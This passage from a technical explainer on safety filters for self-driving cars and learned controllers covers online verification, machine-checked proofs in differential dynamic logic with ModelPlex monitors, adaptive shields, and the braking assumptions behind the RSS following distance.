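The memory and computation needed grow steeply because each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points, a problem engineers call the *curse of dimensionality*. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points. A simple model of a car on a flat road needs four variables (two position coordinates, heading and speed), which makes 100 million points. Adding a second car with four more variables brings the total to 10¹⁶. Just storing one four-byte number for each point would take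 40 petabytes.

### Checking one plan against every lawful movement

A *predictive safety filter* does its calculation while the car is driving, so it only has to cover the current traffic situation rather than every possible one. At each step it looks for the command closest to the driving controller's that can begin a complete plan ending in a safe state, such as standing still. In the obstacle example, a car that accelerates at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second would still have 58 metres of road and would need only about 41 to stop. A predictive filter would therefore allow the command, whereas the barrier function with α = 0.5 would require braking at 2.5 m/s². The predictive filter has to solve a larger optimisation at every step, because it plans the whole stop instead of one command.

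Other road users make this harder, since the plan has to be safe whatever they do. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich deals with them through *online verification*, in which the car proves each short stretch of its own driving safe just before carrying it out:

1. The driving controller proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The safety layer calculates every place that each road user could lawfully reach at each moment. This is *set-based prediction*.
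3. It attaches an emergency plan to the first part of the path, ending in a safe state, and checks that the car never enters any of those places.
4. If the check succeeds, the car drives the first part. Otherwise it carries out the emergency plan from the last successful check.

If another car is travelling at 10 m/s on a road with a 60 km/h limit, and can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², in two seconds it could be anywhere from 6.25 to 26 metres further on, in any lane it may lawfully enter. The safety layer widens this region to allow for the car's size and for measurement errors. It doesn't have to predict the most likely movement, so an unusual but lawful manoeuvre cannot invalidate the proof. However, the regions grow quickly with time and soon cover most of the road in dense traffic, so the emergency plan has to be short.

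The safety argument is the same induction as for a fallback controller, but nobody has to calculate a recoverable region in advance.

In *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff tested the method on critical urban situations they had recorded in real traffic. They aimed for what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. In one test they connected the safety layer to a planner that ignored other road users, and the car still carried out only safe paths. This is strong evidence that the layer does not rely on the planner. But recorded road users cannot react to the car, and critical scenes alone cannot show how often it would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

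The group has since applied the approach to robot arms. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) used it to supervise neural networks that had learned to handle objects from human demonstrations. Their filter keeps the arm on the network's intended path and can only slow or stop it. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the networks succeeded 91% of the time with no safety layer, about 70% with the new filter and 4% with a barrier function.

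Römer and colleagues explain that filters like the barrier function push the arm sideways into positions that never appeared in the demonstrations, where the network no longer acts reliably. Corrections that are each as small as possible can therefore add up to a large disruption. A driving network trained on human examples might have the same problem if a filter often steered the car to unfamiliar parts of the road, which is a reason to prefer corrections that only slow the car down.

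### What each method needs

| Method | What engineers must supply | Computing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | A finite model of the surroundings | Mostly in advance | No violation if the model is right |
| Probabilistic shield | Probabilities, known or estimated from samples | Mostly in advance | Probability of a violation below a limit |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a suitable h | A small optimisation at each step | No violation while an allowed command exists |
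| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Very heavy, in advance | No violation, with the largest possible safe set |
| Predictive safety filter | Equations of motion and a safe final state | A larger optimisation at each step | No violation if a safe plan exists at the start |
| Online verification | Limits on the car and on lawful movement by others | Heavy, while driving | No crash while everyone stays within the limits |

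Engineers can combine these methods, for example by using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the safety value for a problem with few variables and then using that value as the barrier function h. Online verification is the most natural fit for a car in city traffic, where the number of nearby road users keeps changing, because the other methods need either a model of the whole situation in advance or a new h for each kind of encounter.

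### Filters that learn

Another way to avoid the curse of dimensionality is to train a neural network to estimate the safety value. The network can take camera images as input, so engineers don't need a grid or even a list of variables. But its estimates are sometimes wrong, especially in situations unlike its training data, so a filter that relies on them may let a dangerous command through.

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for putting error margins on the output of any predictor. It measures the predictor's errors on past examples and picks a margin that would have covered, say, 95% of them. The margin will cover a new example with at least 95% probability, provided that the old and new examples were equally likely to have come in any order. Successive moments of a drive do not meet this condition, because each depends on the one before. Huriot and colleagues therefore use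 an adaptive version that adjusts the margin throughout the drive.

One adaptive filter uses a network to estimate the safety value of each proposed command. One step later, the software calculates an updated value for the same command from the car's new state. If the first estimate was too optimistic by more than the filter's margin, the step counts as an error. The filter increases the margin after frequent errors and reduces it after a run of good estimates. In the extreme case, it rejects every proposed command and hands control to a learned safe policy. In two simulated navigation tasks, this filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold.

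The method guarantees that the long-run share of errors approaches a target the user picks, such as 5%. If the filter runs ten times a second, starts at that target and adjusts in steps of 0.01, the share of errors could still be as high as 21% after one minute, according to the theorem behind the method. It takes 16 minutes to be sure that the share is within one percentage point of the target.

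Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee. It holds only on average over a long drive, so an error can still occur at any moment, and errors might cluster in the few seconds before a crash. The filter also measures its errors against the network's own later estimate, not against the true distance to danger, so it may record no errors when the network is consistently wrong about a hazard. Even when the filter detects a danger correctly, it hands control to a policy that nobody has proved safe.

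## Machine-checked proofs and the monitors built from them

A filter that relies on a learned estimate lacks the certainty of a proof. Other researchers have tried to make the proofs more reliable. A handwritten proof can contain an unnoticed gap, and an engineer can get a sign or a unit wrong when turning its formula into code. A *theorem prover* is a program that catches the gaps by checking every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. To avoid the coding mistakes, the computer scientist André Platzer and colleagues derive the safety layer's checks from the finished proof.

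### Describing software and motion together

A car's software makes decisions at separate moments, but the car moves continuously. Engineers call such a mixture a *hybrid system*. *Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, describes both parts in one small programming language. A program in this language can:

- give a variable a particular value, or any value at all;
- test a condition and abandon the run if the condition is false;
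- choose freely between two actions;
- let quantities change for a while according to differential equations, so that position changes at the rate v and speed at the rate a;
- repeat a step any number of times.

The free choices make the proofs general. A proof about a program that may either brake or accelerate covers every controller that picks between the two, including a neural network.

Safety statements in dL usually have the same shape:

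Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Ctrl is one decision by the controller, and Plant is the car's motion until the next decision. The semicolon means "followed by", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if Init is true when the car sets off, Safe is true after any number of cycles of decision and motion, whichever permitted choices the controller makes. The motion may end at any instant within a cycle, so the formula covers every moment of a journey of any length.

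KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Platzer (2025) notes that verifying hybrid systems is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. People therefore often have to supply the main ideas, such as the invariant, while KeYmaera X does the algebra and checks each step.

### A car approaching a stop line

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the logic with a car approaching a stop sign. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to a train that must stop before a fixed point.

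Suppose the car is at position x with speed v, and the stop line is at position e. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between braking at B and accelerating at A. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The left side is the position where the car would stop if it accelerated for the full T seconds and then braked. The car covers vT + AT²/2 while accelerating, reaching a speed of v + AT, and the last term is its stopping distance from that speed. With v = 20 m/s, T = 0.1 s, A = 2 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the car needs 2 + 0.01 + 40.8 metres, so the controller may accelerate only if at least 42.8 metres remain and must otherwise brake.

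Safe is the condition x ≤ e, meaning that the car has not crossed the line. As in the motorway example, the proof needs a stronger condition as its invariant:

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

The condition means that the car would stop before the line if it braked now. Init includes the condition, so it is true at the start. The proof that it stays true through each cycle uses the rate of change of its left side, which is v + v·a/B for an acceleration of a.

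If the car brakes, a is −B and the rate of change is zero, because each metre the car covers shortens its stopping distance by exactly one metre. For example, a car at 20 m/s that has 42 metres left and needs 40 to stop has two metres to spare. A tenth of a second later it has 40.025 metres left and needs 38.025 to stop, so the margin is still two metres.

If the car accelerates, the left side grows, but the controller has already calculated that it will not exceed e after a full T seconds. If the next decision comes sooner, the left side will have grown less.

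The invariant therefore holds under both choices. Since a stopping distance cannot be negative, the invariant also implies x ≤ e, so the car never crosses the line. The proof leaves A, B and T as symbols, so engineers can use it for a car with different brakes by changing the numbers.

### Deriving a check from the proof

This proof concerns a mathematical model of a car. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a real vehicle is safe only to the extent that the model describes it adequately. The model's controller also differs from the real one because it only lists the permitted choices.

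*ModelPlex*, a method built into KeYmaera X, connects the two. It turns the proved model into an arithmetic formula that compares the values before and after a step, and proves that the model permits the step whenever the formula is true. For the stop line, the formula is true if the controller has left the recorded position and speed unchanged and its new command is either to brake at B, or to accelerate at A when the inequality above holds. The car's computer needs only a few arithmetic operations to evaluate the formula, because the proofs are done in advance.

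A *controller monitor* uses such a formula to check commands. ModelPlex can also produce a *model monitor*, which checks whether the car moves as the differential equations predict. If a car at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s², its speed should be 19.5 m/s a tenth of a second later. A speed of 19.8 m/s would mean the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. A model monitor can detect this only after the car has started to brake, when it may already be too late to stop.

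A Simplex decision module does a similar job to a controller monitor but often lacks the proof that comes with a ModelPlex monitor. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extended ModelPlex to systems that cannot observe every quantity in the model.

### Overriding, restricting and verifying

Engineers can use a ModelPlex formula to override a driving controller's commands, to restrict its choices, or to verify it in advance.

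For monitors that override the controller, the tool *VeriPhy* generates the code that checks and replaces commands, and proves that the computer's arithmetic is sound. The safety proof uses exact numbers, but a computer rounds them, and rounding could let through a command that narrowly fails the check. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses the same problem for neural-network controllers.

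Overriding can discard more of the network's output than necessary. Many networks score every available action, and the second choice may be safe when the first is not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduced Justified Speculative Control, which takes the highest-scoring action that passes the check. Suppose a network gives accelerating a score of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1. If accelerating fails the check but holding speed passes, the car holds its speed, whereas an override might make it brake. The method also works during training, so a learner can explore without crashing as long as the model is right.

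If the model monitor detects that the model is wrong, the learner stops optimising for efficient driving and tries to return to a situation that the model covers. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that this approach seems to work when the errors are small and occasional, but is not particularly principled. They also tested whether penalising a learner for rejected actions would teach it to avoid them. In a simple video game, the penalties lowered its score and did not keep it away from unsafe states.

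The last use applies the formula before the car drives. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method for this called VerSAILLE. A verification tool searches for any state within the invariant where the network's output would fail the controller monitor. If no such state exists, the network keeps the invariant true by itself and needs no monitor while driving. Otherwise, the tool can list every region of states where the network fails. The slides *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* report that six of the eight published aircraft collision avoidance networks analysed were unsafe.

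This approach avoids having to define a car in terms of pixels, because the network receives positions and speeds instead of camera images. It also avoids simulating long journeys, because the dL proof already shows that a journey is safe if each step is safe. The network's size remains an obstacle, and engineers must repeat the verification whenever they retrain it. The two uses that check commands while the car is driving do not have this drawback.

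### The 2025 highway study

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried all three uses on one driving problem in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. The problem came from an ABZ 2025 conference challenge in which a neural network drives a simulated car on a motorway.

The model contains the self-driving car and one other car on a single straight lane. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit. The other car can change its acceleration at any moment to any value within its limits. The self-driving car makes a decision at least once every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals. Its braking strength may vary but never falls below a known minimum.

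When the self-driving car is behind, its condition depends on the command that the network proposes. With the values from the earlier motorway example (both cars at 30 m/s, half a second between decisions, guaranteed braking of 5 m/s² and braking by the leader of up to 8 m/s²), the car needs these gaps:

| Proposed command | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 58.35 m |
| Hold speed | 48.75 m |
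| Brake at 2 m/s² | 42.6 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 33.75 m |

The minimum gap for accelerating equals the RSS distance because both calculations assume the same worst case. With a gap of 50 metres, the network may hold the car's speed or brake, but not accelerate.

Prebet and colleagues proved that if the cars start far enough apart, they never collide, however long the journey. The proof for a self-driving car following the other car has 21,068 steps, which KeYmaera X checked in about 15 seconds.

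They also proved a matching rule for a self-driving car in front, which must speed up if the car behind comes too close. RSS leaves out this duty because of a conflict that cannot arise in a model with only one other car.

#### A brake command that accelerates

The proof assumes that a brake command slows the car, as the challenge's written specification requires. But in highway-env, the simulator supplied with the challenge, the networks provided by the organisers had a "brake" command that lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A simpler controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated.

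The proof therefore did not apply to those networks. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that could brake, hold its speed or accelerate directly, and tried to verify it with a tool called NCubeV.

#### Two networks that failed

For the first network, the tool took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of states in which the network broke the rule. Breaking the rule does not always cause a crash, because the car ahead may not brake hard, so the researchers simulated an example from each region. With the simulator's usual traffic, there were 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

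They attribute the failures largely to the training. The simulated traffic followed a model originally developed to study congestion, and its cars rarely braked hard. The network had also learned to rely on full braking power, although the specification allowed weaker brakes.

The runtime checks worked much better. In 1,000 simulated runs, the car began with enough room but the car ahead braked hard. The unprotected network crashed in 996 of them. It never crashed with either the override or Justified Speculative Control, and its average score rose from 5.4 to 16.5. In ordinary traffic, Justified Speculative Control matched the best score. It held the car's speed in 6.3% of time steps, whereas the override never did.

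These checks were partial versions of the verified tools. The override was written in Python, without VeriPhy's guarantees about the generated code. The researchers also had to relax the model monitor, because the simulator departed from the model so often that Justified Speculative Control would otherwise have been switched off most of the time.

For the second network, they changed the training so that other cars often braked hard and the car usually started with enough room. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs in which the car ahead braked hard.

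NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 regions where the network broke the rule. Simulating an example from each produced 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking. The 1,000 clean runs had missed all of these failures. The larger crash totals do not prove that the second network was worse, because its verification covered up to five cars instead of two and assumed different brakes. The totals also do not give an accident rate, because the tool searches for failures everywhere, including in situations that a car would rarely meet.

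In 221 of these simulations, the car crashed even when it braked as the proof requires. These crashes were caused by the simulator, which calculates motion in short steps, and they disappeared when the researchers made the steps smaller. In almost all of the 221 simulations, the network's own choice still led to a crash.

Neither network passed verification, so the study is stronger evidence for using runtime checks than for replacing them with a network verified in advance.

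### Beyond a single straight lane

The highway model leaves out lane changes, bends and steering, and it assumes exact knowledge of both cars' positions and speeds. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) had already given a broader proof that a cruise-control system avoids collisions among any number of cars on any number of lanes, even when cars join or leave the motorway. They did not apply it to a neural network.

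Steering makes the mathematics harder, so researchers simplify the model and then have to deal with the ways it differs from the car's behaviour. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) tested a ModelPlex monitor on a small simulated racing car driven by a neural network. The monitor checked whether the car could still reach the next point on its planned path at a suitable speed. It repeatedly raised alarms even on a track where the network drove well, partly because the model did not include wheel slip and counter-steering.

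A more detailed model would have reduced the alarms but made proofs harder. Lin and colleagues instead added a second check, which calculates everywhere the car could go in the next few moments. The fallback controller takes over only if the car might hit something or leave the track in that time. On two other tracks, the car ran off the road under the network alone but stayed on with the combined system. However, the car sometimes drives with only a short-term safety guarantee.

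In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) applied the approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system also used on real roads. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified vehicle stays close to its planned path and can reach a target point on it. Ishii then checked whether Autoware's steering and speed control behaved like the simplified vehicle in simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo.

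With margins of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, about 84% of the recorded stretches of driving met all the proof's conditions in a basic simulator, and 77% in a more detailed one. The vehicle reached its target in all of these. The proof does not apply to the other stretches, although the vehicle sometimes reached its target in those too. Ishii checked recordings after each drive, so the monitor could not intervene. The theorem also covers only path following, which prevents a collision only if the path is clear.

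### Shields that learn about the car

A fixed model has to allow for the worst vehicle it might describe. If the brakes could deliver anywhere from 3.5 to 5 m/s², the safety layer must use 3.5, even in a car with better brakes.

One remedy is to start with several models, as in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019). Each model has its own proof, and at first the learner may take only actions that are safe under all of them. The software discards any model that the observed motion contradicts, which can make more actions available. The learner can also choose actions that help distinguish the models. But the guarantee holds only if one of the original models is accurate.

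Feng and colleagues replace the list with a continuous range. Their *adaptive shields* use a proof in which the controller has only upper or lower bounds on some quantities. As the vehicle takes measurements, the bounds tighten and the control envelope grows. Their examples involve trains, a robot and aircraft, but the braking calculation is the same for a car.

Suppose that a command u produces an actual acceleration of θ·u + φ. Here θ (theta) measures how strongly the vehicle responds, and φ (phi) is a constant disturbance. If the hardest braking command is B, the vehicle can rely on braking of at least

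(lowest possible θ) × B − (highest possible φ)

With B = 5 m/s², θ at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.5, the guaranteed braking is 3.5 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s takes 57 metres. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.65 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 43 metres.

The proof treats the bounds as symbols, so no new proof is needed when their values change. It must also establish that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. Otherwise, a car that learned a tighter bound could have no permitted command left.

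The same approach works for a slope that varies along the route if the designer assumes a limit on how quickly the slope can change with distance. A measurement at one point then also gives some information about the road ahead, though less about points farther away.

#### Why the guarantee becomes probabilistic

Sensor readings contain random error, so no finite number of them can establish a bound with certainty. Feng and colleagues instead calculate a bound whose chance of being wrong is no higher than a limit the designer chooses. Suppose the readings of the slope's effect on acceleration have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-100-million chance that the bound is wrong. A bound based on a single reading then needs a margin of about 1.7 m/s², which is so large that the bound is almost useless. If the slope is constant,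 a bound based on the average of 100 independent readings needs a margin of about 0.17 m/s².

Each new bound uses up part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designer will tolerate, such as one in a million. Once the budget runs out, the shield stops learning but keeps the bounds it already has. Feng and colleagues prove that if the vehicle matches the rest of the model, it stays safe for ever with probability at least one minus the budget.

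A separate program, which can itself be a neural network, decides when to use the budget and which readings to combine. It must do this without access to the readings' values. If it could take twenty readings and keep only the most favourable, the bound would be wrong much more often than calculated. The shield also prevents the program from using the same reading in more than one control cycle.

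#### Results on trains, a robot and aircraft

Feng and colleagues compared learners with no shield, an adaptive shield or a fixed shield. The figures are averages over three training runs, and a higher score is better.

| Task | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
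| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes during or after training. On the irregular tracks, the adaptive shield recovered about four-fifths of the score lost with the fixed one. The robot could not cross the river with a fixed shield, because it never learned where the bridge was. With an adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

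The absence of crashes is weak evidence for failure probabilities as small as those in the theorem, which were one in ten million per attempt for most tasks. The simulated vehicles also matched the models used in the proofs, and a real car may not.

In the braking example, θ and φ must stay constant, and the shield only tightens its bounds. A car that had learned about its brakes on a dry road would therefore rely on the same braking figure on ice.

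## What the proofs assume about brakes, roads and other drivers

The RSS following distance depends on two speeds and four constants. Two of the constants are the follower's guaranteed braking (b_min) and the leader's hardest braking (b_max), which must reflect everything that affects how quickly a vehicle stops, from its tyres to the slope of the road. Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined whether any fixed values can do this in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Koopman and Osyk worked at the safety company Edge Case Research, and Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research.

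### A collision halfway through braking

The researchers found a crash that the formula misses. It can happen when the car behind has better brakes than the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The leader brakes at 5 m/s². The follower takes one second to respond, without accelerating, and then brakes at 9 m/s². It covers 30 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking, and the leader stops in 90 metres. The formula gives

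30 + 50 − 90 = −10 metres,

which counts as a minimum gap of zero. On paper, the follower could drive with its bumper touching the leader's, because it would come to rest ten metres further back.

The follower would have to pass through the leader to get there. During the first second, the leader slows to 25 m/s and the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres. The follower is then 5 m/s faster but brakes 4 m/s² harder, so the two speeds match 1.25 seconds later, after the gap has shrunk by another 3.1 metres. The follower therefore needs an initial gap of more than 5.6 metres.

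Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's hardest braking. But they mention this assumption only in the proof, not in the result, so an engineer who copies the formula may never notice it. To check the result in a theorem prover, they would have had to state the assumption as part of it.

The assumption is true for the values in the earlier motorway example, 5 and 8 m/s², but can become false when developers adjust them to allow shorter gaps. For instance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for self-driving cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. A developer might also choose a lower b_max for a heavy lorry ahead.

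Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by adding a second distance. Let w be how much faster the follower is than the leader at the end of the response time:

w = (v_r + a·ρ) − (v_f − b_max·ρ)

If w is positive and b_min is greater than b_max, the gap must be at least the original distance and also at least

(v_r − v_f)·ρ + (a + b_max)·ρ²/2 + w²/(2·(b_min − b_max))

The first two terms give the gap lost during the response time (2.5 metres in the example), and the last gives the gap lost while the speeds converge (3.1 metres). *ScenePilot* uses a version of the last term in its own distance formula, which has no response time.

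The correction also applies only if both cars are still moving when their speeds match. Koopman and colleagues explain this in their appendix but leave it out of the formula's conditions. Suppose a follower at 30 m/s approaches a leader at 10 m/s, with the same one-second response and braking of 9 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. The leader stops before the speeds can match, so the original formula correctly gives 73.75 metres. The corrected formula would give 416 metres, which is safe but more than five times what the car needs.

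### What the braking figures have to cover

On a flat road, a car can brake at no more than μ·g, where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ (mu) is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. If μ is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice, the limits are about 6.9 and 1 m/s².

On a downhill slope of angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward, so the braking limit becomes g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ). A 10% downhill slope reduces the dry limit from 6.9 to 5.9 m/s². On ice it reduces the limit to zero, so a car that starts to slide cannot stop until the slope ends.

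On a bend, the tyres also have to turn the car, which uses some of the same friction. At 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 80 metres, turning takes 5 m/s². In the simplest model, this leaves about 4.7 m/s² for braking on a dry road.

The car's own brakes may be weaker than its software assumes because they are overheated, worn or wet. In the motorway example, the follower keeps a gap of 58.35 metres and relies on braking at 5 m/s². If its brakes deliver only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stationary leader at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h).

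The car has even less information about the vehicle ahead. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but owners can fit better brakes and tyres, and some materials have enough grip to exceed this limit. RSS could assume that the vehicle ahead has the best brakes on the road, but *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a self-driving car would then have to follow every vehicle at the distance needed behind a race car.

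The two cars may be on different surfaces. In one example from Koopman and colleagues, the lead car brakes on a strip of road that traffic has cleared of snow, while the following car is slightly to one side, on ice. A weather service can report average conditions for that road, but not those under each tyre.

### One setting for dry roads and ice

Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a half-second response and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. These are some of their results:

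| Follower's guaranteed braking | Leader's hardest braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g (dry road) | 1 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.6 g (dry road) | No limit | 72.4 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 0.3 g | 621 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 1 g | 695 m |

Most of the difference comes from the follower's stopping distance. After accelerating for half a second, the follower is travelling at 26.5 m/s and needs about 60 metres to stop when braking at 0.6 g, but 714 metres at 0.05 g.

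If a developer chose a single setting to cover ice, the car would leave a gap of almost 700 metres even on a dry summer day. If every car did this at 90 km/h, a motorway lane would carry about 130 vehicles an hour, compared with about 2,000 at the dry-road gap. The dry-road setting would allow normal traffic, but its guarantee would not apply on ice.

Even a very large gap does not prevent every collision. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice on the lower part of both slopes. The lead car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the car behind it at the bottom.

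### Dividing the road into small domains

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many *micro operational design domains*, or micro-ODDs, each with its own limits on conditions such as friction, slope and speed. One might cover flat, dry motorways at 54 to 56 mph, and another icy hills. Engineers prove that a following distance is safe in the worst conditions within each micro-ODD, and the car switches between micro-ODDs as conditions change.

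Probabilities affect only the choice of domain and do not appear in the proofs. The car estimates which domain it is in from maps, weather data, its own sensors and prior expectations about risk. In near-freezing weather, it would switch to an icy domain before crossing a bridge, even if nothing had detected ice there. If a ball rolled into the street, it would switch to a domain with a very low speed, because a child might follow. It could also use messages from other vehicles to choose a domain, but no proof would depend on them.

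Developers could put cars on the road before finishing every domain. They could begin with a cautious one that kept the car below about 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then add faster ones for common situations. They could also test the worst case in each domain with a real car. In conditions outside all the planned domains, a defensive domain would usually make the car stop.

Koopman and colleagues considered putting probability distributions directly into the RSS formula, but thought this would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They also objected to choosing a "worst case" that is only probably the worst, because this hides the uncertainty.

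### Where the uncertainty goes

The researchers acknowledge that micro-ODDs do not remove uncertainty and may seem only to move it elsewhere. They argue that it is still useful to separate clearly what engineers can prove from what the car must estimate. With this separation, developers can measure how often the car chooses the wrong domain and make it choose a stricter one when in doubt.

But the car's safety also depends on choosing the right domain. Suppose it wrongly chooses the dry domain on an icy road once every 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these mistakes leads to a fatal crash. The car would then have 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, a hundred times Mobileye's target, even if every proof were correct.

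Switching domains causes another problem, because each proof requires the car to start with a safe gap. A car following at 25 m/s with a gap of 40.5 metres needs 695 metres once it reaches ice, so the proof for ice does not apply. With the same assumptions and both cars at equal speed, 40.5 metres is enough on ice only up to about 17 km/h. The car therefore has to slow down before it reaches the ice, so it has to predict where the ice will be.

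Some uncertainty also remains inside the domains. Koopman and colleagues recommend separate domains only for differences that the car can observe or estimate well, but the car usually can't inspect the brakes of the one in front. A domain for dry roads that assumes the car in front never brakes harder than 1 g therefore still relies on a worst-case assumption that is only probably true.

The number of domains also grows quickly. The researchers' full table has 42 combinations of braking ranges for one pair of speeds. Dividing each car's speed into ten ranges would increase that to 4,200, although engineers could merge rare cases into larger, more cautious domains.

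Micro-ODDs therefore move most of the uncertainty into a step that developers can test, but they do not show that this step is reliable enough. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of choosing a domain to future work. The adaptive shields described earlier limit the probability of error when a car learns its limits while driving, but only for quantities that behave as the model assumes.

### When other people break the assumptions

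If the leader brakes harder than b_max, the theorem does not apply. In the motorway example, b_max is 8 m/s². If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the follower could hit it at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

That happens only if the follower also accelerates for half a second and then brakes at just 5 m/s². If it instead held its speed for the half second and braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with 32 metres to spare. The guarantee no longer holds once an assumption fails, but the car may still avoid a crash.

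The single-lane proof also assumes that nobody reverses. RSS has a separate rule for cars moving towards each other, which requires the gap to cover both stopping distances. The rule assumes that the car going the wrong way brakes harder. For example, two cars might approach each other, each travelling at 15 m/s and accelerating at up to 3 m/s² during a half-second response time. If the car in its correct lane then brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 5 m/s², they need a gap of 88 metres.

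Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out the proof for this distance because they considered it straightforward, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a formal one. The guarantee depends on both cars braking. If the wrong-way driver keeps going, the self-driving car can stop in its lane and still be hit.

Cars a safe distance apart can also crash if the one in front reverses, for example when a stationary car suddenly backs into a parking space very fast. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the rear car may not be responsible, as in their example of the car rolling back down a hill.

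The single-lane proof requires the gap to change smoothly, but a vehicle cutting in shrinks it instantly. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too close is at fault. The follower still has to brake, but the proof no longer shows that braking will be enough.

Koopman and colleagues also list the opposite case, a cut-out, in which the leader swerves away and reveals a much slower vehicle. Suppose the follower is 58.35 metres behind the leader at 30 m/s, and the leader swerves 20 metres before a stationary car. If the leader is five metres long, the follower has 83 metres to stop. Even if it doesn't accelerate during its half-second response, it must then brake at about 6.6 m/s², harder than the 5 m/s² it relies on. It can avoid braking this hard only if it detects the stationary car before the leader swerves.

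### Fitting the numbers to real traffic

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff write in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not clearly define that distance. Regulators have set few of the numbers needed to calculate it. When IEEE (2022) presented its standard on assumptions, it cited a German rule that lets a self-driving system assume the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The only other example it found was a UN rule for lane-keeping systems, which treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency.

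Engineers have therefore chosen their own values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, suggests 8 m/s² for the hardest braking by the car in front, based on a rule of thumb from German driving schools. It also notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². In the motorway example, raising this value from 8 to 12 m/s² increases the minimum gap from 58 to 77 metres.

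*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) instead sets the follower's braking so that the result roughly matches another German rule, which is to leave half the speedometer reading in metres. At 108 km/h (30 m/s), that rule gives 54 metres. The different values lead to very different gaps at that speed:

| Values | Response time | Follower's acceleration | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Gap |
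|---|---|---|---|---|---|
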